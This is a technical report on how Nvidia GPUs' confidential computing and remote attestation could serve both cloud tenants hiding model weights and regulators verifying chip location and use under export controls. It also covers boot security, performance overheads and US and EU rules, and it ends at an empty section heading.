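# Confidential computing and governance attestation on the same AI chip

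## What tenants want hidden and what regulators want proved

Confidential computing uses hardware to let a computer process data that the computer's owner cannot read. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its own state, and a distant party checks the signature before relying on the chip. Nvidia builds both into its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most large AI models).

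Cloud customers want these techniques for secrecy, while governments and treaty designers want to use attestation to get signed statements about where AI chips are, whether anyone has altered them and what they are doing. Both uses rely on the root of trust, which is the key and circuitry that the manufacturer fixes in each chip. Every later signature depends on it. Whether one root can serve both uses without showing regulators or cloud companies what customers run depends on what each party needs to know and what it wants to keep secret.

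### Four parties and eight GPUs

Suppose a company rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud provider in another country to run a language model it has trained. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, has the model. The provider's software controls the server and its staff can open the case, so the company wants the weights hidden from the provider. The GPUs are also subject to export controls, and the provider must show a regulator that they are still where they should be.

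The tenant is the company that rents accelerators and runs its code and data on them. The provider, or operator, owns or runs the machines and has physical access to them. The regulator is any outside party entitled to proof about chip use, such as a government agency, a treaty body or an auditor. The fourth party is the chip maker. It may never see the server, but every signature from the GPUs traces back to a key that it installed in them or vouched for.

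Both halves of the example exist today. Nvidia supports confidential computing across up to eight linked GPUs on its Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 servers. Nvidia also has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies chips' identity and location. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency.

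### Hiding data while a chip works on it

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The tenant can encrypt its weights on the operator's disks ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"). But ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so while the weights are "in use" they must sit unencrypted in the GPUs' memory, where the operator's software could copy them.

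Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by computing directly on encrypted data, but it is slow, and by itself it cannot show that the right program ran. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, makes this comparison in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The paper adopts a different approach, confidential computing, which it defines as the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE gives some assurance that outsiders, including the operator's administrators and anyone with physical access to the machine, cannot read or alter the data inside it and cannot alter the code. Only some TEEs also hide the code. Weights count as data, so the tenant's weights in the example get the basic protection, but a company whose training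 program is a trade secret would also need to check that the TEE hides code.

On a cloud server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the operator controls the program that divides one physical server into several of them, called the hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Nvidia's confidential mode, called CC mode, brings the GPU inside the TEE. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU boots into a confidential state, and encryption covers its links to the processor and to other GPUs. "Encryption of data in use" is a loose name for this, because the chips still compute on unencrypted numbers. Encryption and access locks protect the places where the operator could otherwise read those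 numbers.

The protection has to sit in hardware because any layer of a computer can undermine the layers above it. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make spying on a TEE not worthwhile for an attacker, and it concedes that nation states may judge this differently. Its threat model excludes invasive physical attacks, sabotage during chip manufacture, and attacks that only stop the machine from working. That may be enough for a tenant hiding weights from a commercial cloud company, but it is much less reassuring for a regulator, because the party with a reason to cheat could be a government.

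### Proving what a chip is running

A TEE is useful to a tenant only if the tenant can tell it from an imitation. Otherwise, the operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential and receive the tenant's weights. Attestation lets the tenant tell the difference, using four tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. When a chip hashes its own firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it), other software or its settings, the result is called a measurement. A measurement reveals nothing readable, but anyone who already has a candidate file can hash it and check whether the two match. Hashing therefore hides the contents of a secret file fairly well,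 but people can identify a publicly available model by comparing hashes.

The chip digitally signs statements about its state with a private attestation key, which derives from the root of trust and stays inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but whether the message is true depends on how the chip gathered the information in it.

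The tenant cannot know the public keys of these eight GPUs in advance, so it relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given device. The chip maker signs each device's certificate, usually through one or more intermediate keys that have certificates of their own. The tenant follows this certificate chain up to the chip maker's root certificate, which it already holds. That one certificate is enough to check every GPU the company has made, but whoever controls its private key can also certify a fake device.

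The last tool is the nonce, a fresh random number that the checking party sends with each request. Without it, the operator could record a clean report on Monday, change the firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report on Wednesday. If the chip must sign the nonce *n* together with its measurements *m*, as Sign(*m*, *n*), an old report fails the check. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The chip may have collected the signed values long before, for instance when it booted. This matters a good deal if one of those values is a location, which may have changed since.

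The steps for the tenant in the example are roughly as follows. They draw on Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, which describes the version for containers (packaged applications).

1. The tenant encrypts its weights, uploads them and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only under conditions the tenant has set.
2. The operator's server starts a confidential virtual machine with the eight GPUs attached, and the hardware measures what it loads.
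3. Software inside the virtual machine asks for the key and obtains a fresh nonce.
4. The processor and the GPUs each produce an attestation report: a signed list of measurements, made for this one request. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same step for a Hopper GPU, whose report lets a checker confirm that it is a genuine Nvidia Hopper chip in confidential mode.
5. The checking service follows the certificate chains, looks for its nonce and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
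6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the protected memory, where the weights can at last be decrypted.

Nvidia stresses that the weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds, so the operator's own system never holds a readable copy. If attestation fails, the tenant is delayed, but its weights stay secret.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334* names the roles in this exchange. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release a key. The manufacturer usually fills two supporting roles. As endorser, it vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence, and as reference value provider, it supplies the measurements that a healthy device should show. In *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference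 Measurement Sharing*, Nvidia describes itself as filling both roles for its networking products.

The names belong to jobs, and one organisation can hold several of them. In the running example they could fall like this:

| Role | Tenant's check | Regulator's check |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The processor and the eight GPUs | The same eight GPUs |
| Verifier | The tenant's software, or a service the tenant trusts | The regulator's software, or a service the regulator trusts |
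| Relying party | The key broker | The agency judging the operator's compliance |
| Endorser | The chip makers | The GPU maker |
| Reference value provider | The chip makers, and the tenant for its own software | The GPU maker, and whoever sets the rules |

In principle, the two columns are close to identical. Birkholz and colleagues expect one device to produce evidence for different relying parties and uses, and they describe two ways to have that evidence checked. In the "passport model", the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a result and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence itself and forwards it to a verifier. The choice matters to tenants because a regulator might see only a yes or no under the passport model, but may handle the raw evidence under the background-check model.

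Writing on AI governance often blurs the roles in attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, treats the AI developer as the attester and the regulator as the verifier. *RFC 9334* uses stricter terms, in which the machine is the attester and the regulator need not be the verifier. The regulator could instead rely on a result from a third party that both it and the developer trust.

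### Where the two purposes pull apart

The tenant wants to check, at a time it chooses, that it is using a genuine GPU in confidential mode with the firmware it expects. Any GPU that meets these conditions will do. The regulator in the example needs to know about eight particular chips, and must keep checking for as long as the export conditions last, even when no tenant is using them. Birkholz and colleagues draw the same distinction with office laptops. If an employer's policy accepts every healthy laptop from one manufacturer, the employer can't use it to identify the laptops it owns. To do that, the verifier needs information specific to each device, which also makes it possible to track the device.

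The incentives differ too. When the tenant checks the server, the operator wants the check to pass because it wants the business, and the tenant can withhold its key if the check fails. The regulator has no key to withhold. It wants proof of a governance claim, meaning a statement about a chip or its use, and the truth may lose the operator a licence or the tenant its access to the chips. For example, an operator that has resold its GPUs has every reason to keep reporting their old address. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries as beyond dispute. The operator or tenant may also have reason to hide who the customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a US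 rule in force since 19 November 2026, whether certain data centres need a licence for their chips depends partly on where their customers' parent companies have their headquarters.

Signed evidence appeals to regulators because the alternative is to take the operator's word. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring what happened from verifying that the monitoring report is true. But evidence strong enough to settle a dispute may also reveal more than the regulator asked for. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence and results can reveal a great deal about a device's internal state and potentially about its users. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the hardware model and a universal device identifier among the fields of an attestation result. In the tenant's own check, those details go to a party the tenant chose, but a regulator's check sends them to an outsider, perhaps a foreign government,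 and perhaps through the operator from whom the tenant was hiding.

### Six conditions for a shared root

One root of trust can serve the tenant and the regulator together if all of the following hold.

1. The chip can support the claim. A GPU can measure its own firmware, but it has no built-in knowledge of national borders or of who owns its tenant. A signature adds nothing to a fact that the chip has no way of establishing.

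2. One root can sign for both purposes at the same time. The regulator's request may arrive while the tenant's model is running. If answering it means leaving confidential mode or restarting the GPU, the tenant has to choose between secrecy and compliance.

3. It is possible to prove a fact about a workload without showing the workload. Location concerns the chip alone, but a regulator might also ask whether the tenant is training a model above some size. One approach is a checking program, which runs inside a TEE, reads the private data and releases only an agreed answer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the underlying idea as a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to certain users. Tenant and regulator would still have to agree on what the program may release.

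4. The evidence does not expose tenants indirectly. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that a device's keys can identify it uniquely and let an adversary monitor its activity. This is one form of linkability, the ability to tell that two reports came from the same chip or concern the same tenant. Telemetry, the continuous readings of power, temperature and utilisation that operators collect anyway, may give away more. Even a bare "pass" can leak, if the person reading it knows which values the policy accepts.

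5. Nobody can forge or withhold the evidence unnoticed. An operator that cannot fake a report can still unplug the server or block its messages, and TEEs are not designed to prevent that. For the tenant, silence is a reason to keep its key. The regulator has to work out whether it is looking at a broken cable or a smuggled GPU.

6. Both sides accept whoever controls the root. The tenant must believe that the chip maker will not sign for a fake GPU that hands over its weights, and the regulator must believe that it will not vouch for chips that are somewhere else. In the example the tenant, the operator, the regulator and the chip maker may answer to four different governments, any of which could put pressure on the company that holds the signing keys.

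## How an Nvidia GPU protects a tenant and proves its own state

A GPU's signed reports are trustworthy only if the GPU starts in a known state. Between power-on and the tenant's first computation, an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode checks its firmware, derives a signing key, blocks the operator's software from accessing its memory, and agrees on encryption keys with the tenant's virtual machine.

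Nvidia has published overviews, patents and some driver code, but no full specification, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed outside account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed software and compared the results with the patents. They tested one H100, a Hopper GPU, attached to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD processors. Their findings are therefore best supported for Hopper, and they inferred some of the internal steps.

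### Secure boot

The operator controls the server, so it could try to load altered firmware onto the GPU. Secure boot guards against this. Each stage of start-up checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage before letting it run, and the hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

Three small processors inside the GPU share the work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, the software that the rest of the computer uses to control the GPU. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles much of what is specific to confidential mode. An Nvidia engineer has said that the three start in that order. On some boards, a separate security chip from Microchip starts before all three, and both that chip and the FSP's own read-only code check the FSP's firmware.

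On Hopper, the GSP starts like this:

1. The driver puts two pieces of GSP firmware, a small loader and a main program, into ordinary memory.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and allows it to run.
4. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's memory and verifies that too.
5. The GSP starts running the main program.

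The operator can tamper with the firmware while it is in ordinary memory, but gains nothing by doing so, because the GPU copies each piece and then checks the copy.

It is less clear which processor does what afterwards. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but its patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia is moving functions from one processor to the other. They argue that the choice of processor doesn't affect security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That is probably true for a tenant, but an outside auditor would still want to know which processor can reach the signing key.

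### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes it as a private signing key that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. According to the patents, only SEC2 can use it. Tenants and regulators would both have to rely on this key as their root of trust.

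The identity key does not sign attestation reports itself. At start-up, the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a separate attestation key:

attestation key = *f*(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The attestation key is derived in part from the firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation public key. A valid signature from the attestation key therefore links a report to one physical chip and to the firmware it started with.

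The identity is meant to last as long as the chip does. Intel (2026), whose attestation service can check Nvidia GPUs, publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which the certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If someone extracts a chip's key, Nvidia has to revoke the certificate because it won't expire soon enough to help.

### Switching into confidential mode

The operator chooses whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. The GPU can store this setting in a small memory chip on the card, and a change takes effect only at the next reset. The reset also destroys the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the server can access it. The operator therefore can't read a tenant's data by switching confidential mode off while the tenant is using the GPU.

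Once confidential mode is on, most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region" that the operator's software cannot read. A firewall also hides most of the control registers, the storage locations through which software configures a chip. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, returned a non-zero value. Nvidia has not documented what those locations do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why the locations need to stay visible.

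Data centres monitor and repair servers remotely through a management controller, which is separate from the main processor and can normally read a good deal from a GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that confidential mode limits this access to anonymous information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a tenant is doing.

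### The encrypted path between processor and GPU

The tenant's virtual machine and the GPU now need shared keys, because the operator can watch the PCIe connection between them. They set up these keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and establishing secure sessions. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens the session, and the GSP responds. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends a public value and combines the other's value with its own secret. This gives both sides the same master secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public values.

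On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six with SEC2. The other 32 are for the eight copy engines, the circuits that move bulk data. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction for user software and one for each direction for system software.

This handshake comes before attestation, so the virtual machine has an encrypted channel to the GPU before it has checked the GPU's attestation report. Nvidia's white paper and Gu and colleagues' reconstruction both give this order, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives the opposite one, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

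According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025), the driver accepts no workload until either the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag. A careless tenant can therefore set the flag by hand and skip the check. The key broker is the stronger safeguard. In Nvidia's reference design for containers, its policy requires both the processor and the GPU to pass attestation.

The processor blocks devices from accessing a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the GPU cannot fetch the weights directly. Instead, the driver encrypts them inside private memory and places the encrypted copy in a shared area called the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU reads the copy, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way.

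The encryption method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, also detects tampering and replay. For message *i*, the sender uses the key *K* and a counter value *IVᵢ* to turn the data *mᵢ* into scrambled data and a short authentication tag:

(*cᵢ*, *tagᵢ*) = Encrypt(*K*, *IVᵢ*, *mᵢ*)

The receiver keeps its own counter. If the operator changes a message or resends an old one, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

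Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the processor and the GPU and found gaps in this protection. Commands to the GSP are encrypted, but the headers of their queues are not, so the operator can see when commands are sent and completed. The operator might also reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers in those headers. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The signals that confirm memory has been wiped were also unprotected.

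None of these gaps exposed a tenant's weights or prompts. But weights and programs, the most valuable traffic, travel through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running code on GPUs. Because CUDA's software is closed, the researchers could not confirm how it protects that traffic and could only reason about what Nvidia ought to be doing. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

A newer design removes the bounce buffer. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU into its trusted area, so the GPU can read private memory directly. The processor, the GPU, their software and any switch in between must all support the design. Nvidia's white paper lists it as an option for Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues note that, as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver, Hopper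 and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. They also note that the first pieces of Linux support arrived in February 2026. The Blackwell benchmark from later that year still describes TDISP as a future feature on its system.

### One verification from start to finish

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example now checks one of its eight GPUs. Gu and colleagues traced this process on Hopper, and according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the steps are the same for a single Blackwell GPU.

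1. The verifier collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. Certificates for the provisioner (the authority that signs device identities), the GPU model and Nvidia's root come from the driver.
2. It throws away the root certificate it has just received and substitutes its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. Then it checks each signature up the chain.
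3. It asks Nvidia's revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates.
4. It obtains the attestation report, and checks the signature and the nonce.
5. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) from the report. For each version it downloads a reference integrity manifest, Nvidia's signed list of expected measurements. It checks these manifests against a separate root certificate.
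6. It compares the measurements in the report with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The tenant can leave most of this to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which receives the evidence and returns a signed result. The tenant can also run a local verifier. This takes Nvidia's service out of the decision, but as Intel points out, the verifier still needs Nvidia's reference manifests and certificate status.

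Availability also depends on Nvidia. If Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A tenant can wait and try again, but a regulator would also have to rule out an outage before treating a missing result as suspicious.

### What the signed evidence covers

The GPU's report contains 64 records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record has a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the report and produces a more readable result. In Intel's sample, each GPU's entry gives the hardware model, the device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and the outcome of each check.

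The report also shows whether the GPU is in full confidential mode or a similar-looking developer mode, which keeps encryption on but leaves the performance counters open. Nvidia states that a GPU in developer mode fails attestation.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | GPU report |
| Which firmware is it running? | GPU report |
| Is confidential mode on? | GPU report |
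| What system software did the virtual machine start with? | CPU report |
| Which model and data is the tenant using? | Neither report on its own |
| Is it training a model, and with how much computation? | Neither report on its own |
| Where is the GPU, and who owns it? | Neither report on its own |

The last three rows include most of what an AI regulator would want to ask. The GPU report also shows only the chip's present state and contains no record of past jobs.

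### Tying the GPU to the tenant's software

The processor's TEE provides the measurements of the tenant's own software. For Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's white paper requires Intel processors with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD processors with Secure Encrypted Virtualization, preferably the stronger SEV-SNP version.

A TDX virtual machine obtains a signed report called a quote. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the quote contains measurements of TDX's trusted components and of the software loaded in the virtual machine, and its certificates lead back to Intel. *EnclaveX* describes both TDX and SEV-SNP as giving the relying party a CPU-signed report with measurements taken at boot.

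A measurement taken at boot doesn't automatically include a program or model that arrives later, so Nvidia's reference design relies on the measured system to control what happens after boot. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* calls for signed container images, a policy on what the software may do, and no remote login or administrator's command line. A tenant that trusts the measured system can trust it to enforce those rules.

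The tenant must also know that the GPU in the report is the one its virtual machine is using. Two genuine reports could come from two different servers. Developers have joined the reports in several ways:

- *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) nests one report inside the other. Its software puts the GPU report, along with details of the machine, into a field of the TDX quote reserved for the user's data. Intel's signature then covers both. The design aims to make it harder to move the virtual machine to another server or to replay an old exchange.
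- *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential containers, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole machine and treats the processor as the anchor of trust.
- Intel's service accepts the two pieces of evidence together. It checks the TDX quote itself, sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia, and returns a single signed result with a section for each.

Nesting prevents anyone from swapping in another GPU report afterwards, but it does not show that the processor has examined the GPU, because the processor signs whatever the virtual machine places in the user's field. In all three designs, the tenant still relies on the measured software to fetch the report from the GPU it is actually using. TDISP should strengthen this link, because the GPU would have to pass its checks before it could access the virtual machine's memory.

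Nvidia and Intel disagree about who verifies the CPU's part of the attestation. Nvidia writes in its article on performance that its Remote Attestation Service verifies the GPU's report combined with the CPU's measurements. Intel describes two independent verifiers, with Nvidia's handling only the GPU. Intel's account is more specific and fits Nvidia's own reference design, in which the key-release system holds the CPU's reference values.

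Nvidia's root of trust is enough to verify claims about the GPU itself, but verifying what a tenant ran also requires the CPU's report, whose root of trust belongs to Intel or AMD.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips. The three generations protect this traffic very differently.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
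|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | 1, or up to 8 | 72, with 36 Vera CPUs |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; TDISP/IDE to follow | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access locks; data unencrypted | Probably the same | Protected, by a method Nvidia's product page does not specify |

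On Hopper, full confidential mode covers one GPU. To use eight, a tenant must use a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine, but Nvidia leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Someone who can tap the links or switches could read the data, so attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs.

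Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, but the software for them came later. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper describes eight-GPU confidential computing on Blackwell, while the release notes from the same month allow only one GPU per virtual machine and describe the limit as temporary. A user later confirmed in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with the 590 driver. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

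Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected group to a full rack. Each building block joins two Rubin GPUs to one Vera processor, and Nvidia describes the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 processors and connections as one security domain. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Nvidia says the chips are in full production, but these security descriptions come from the company and the trade press, and outside researchers have studied the H100 far more closely. Because Nvidia makes both the GPU and the processor, a tenant on Vera Rubin would probably depend on Nvidia for the processor's attestation report too.

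Sources disagree on whether confidential mode encrypts GPU memory. *C8s* and the Blackwell benchmark say it does. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works on them. Nvidia's release notes support them, because they mention encryption between GPU and memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it much harder to tap. The evidence suggests that access locks and packaging protect the memory of an H100, and probably of a B200. These defences work against the operator's software, but Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the package.

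### What confidential mode costs

If confidential mode slowed GPUs badly, few tenants would use it, and designing governance around it would have little point. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from Confidential.ai, has the most thorough measurements. The tests used one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each job ran twice on the same GPUs with identical disks, once with GPU confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off.

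| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard SGLang software | 34–39% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
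| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The figures for running models measure lost throughput, and those for training measure extra time per step. The arithmetic inside the GPU hardly slows down. Nearly all of the overhead comes from communication, in two ways.

Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds. The overhead for each step of generating text is then roughly:

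extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 µs

In one test, the serving software made about 185 submissions per step, which predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, enough to cut throughput by a third. Bundling many submissions into one removes most of this delay. The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause, which is that confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the processor. Moving that copy to a separate software worker solved the problem, but standard versions of the serving software did not yet include the change.

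The slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced bandwidth between GPUs by about 10–18% and increased the time for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training slows the most because the GPUs exchange results constantly. Requests with short answers also slow down because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between GPUs, and with little text to generate afterwards, that delay makes up more of the total time.

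Nvidia's own test on eight-GPU B300 hardware gave broadly similar results. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations of prompt length and load, and only two combinations reached 98%. Together, the two tests suggest that well-tuned software usually loses a few per cent of its performance when running models, and more when training them.

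Neither test measured the overhead of attestation. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, which suits a tenant. A regulator might want fresh reports every hour, and these benchmarks don't cover that use.

### Limits on sharing and scale

Cloud companies often divide one GPU among several customers, usually by partitioning the hardware (Multi-Instance GPU) or sharing it through software (virtual GPUs). Nvidia's reference design for containers supports neither method. According to the design's *Release Notes*, every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, so the operator can't rent out some of them as usual, and a tenant using several GPUs together must take all of them in one virtual machine. Nvidia's August 2025 driver release is a little more flexible because it lets several confidential virtual machines share a server, with one GPU each.

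Scaling beyond one server is the more serious limit. Large training runs normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data directly to and from GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks it on Hopper and Blackwell, so data for another server has to go through the processors and the slow encrypted path at both ends. The benchmark did not measure this, and its 10–13% figure for training applies only within one machine. The runs that interest regulators most may use thousands of GPUs, and the overhead of confidential mode on Blackwell at that scale is still unknown. Vera Rubin's larger protected group should help with jobs that fit inside one rack.

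## Which facts regulators want and which a chip can sign

A signed report helps a regulator only if it bears on something the law covers. An Nvidia GPU can sign statements about its identity, firmware and mode. So far, governments have mostly written rules about where chips are, who rents them and how much computing goes into a model. A chip's signature can settle some of these questions but is almost no help with others.

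### What the law asks for

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted who could receive AI chips but mostly not who could rent them. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein traces this to a January 2009 opinion that BIS's export regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity. A company in China that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says its new interim final rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An "interim final" rule applies before the public has commented on it, and this one took effect on 19 November. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

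Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster explains it, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule also covers later changes in use, so an operator that bought its GPUs to serve European customers may need a licence before it takes on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

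"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight GPUs each. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. The tenant in the running example, with eight GPUs, is far below it alone. But the threshold applies across "linked data centres", which share work over a network as a single system, and it is unclear whether several small tenants count together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power supplied to companies, in the plural, while Wiley Rein refers to power supplied to an entity.

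The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the shipping requirement if they file monthly reports.

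The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals with smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip. The department could choose periodic on-site audits, which need no signature from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location pings as other options. A "company attestation" here appears to be a firm's own statement, without cryptography.

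The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had agreed privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. By then, the Act was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the first time for chip-export bills that committee members want in the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal then.

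The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

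TPP describes how fast a group of chips can work, while FLOP counts the operations they perform. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and eight would take about a century. A regulator can work out capacity by counting chips, but it has to track their work over time to learn the total FLOP.

### Seven governance claims

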